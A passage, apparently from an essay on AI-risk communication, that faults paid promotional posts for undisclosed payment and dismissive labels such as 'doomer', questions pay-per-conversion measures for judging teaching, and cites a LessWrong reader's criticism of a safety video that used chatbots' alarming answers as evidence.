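The posts do worse on the four questions than anything from the safety side described here. Almost none disclosed a payment, and labels like "doomer" encourage readers to dismiss an argument before they have heard it. The payment system, a fee per conversion, is close to the measure Trazzi proposed for good AI safety videos. He wanted to reward creators whose viewers act on a danger he believes in, but a marketing company can use the same measure for any client, which is a good reason not to judge teaching by it.

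People are much better at noticing these faults in a message they dislike. A LessWrong reader made this point about a popular AI safety video that quoted chatbots' alarming answers as though they were evidence. The comments on the video had all been positive, but the reader thought the site would have criticised an equally misleading video arguing the other side, and would have been right to do so.
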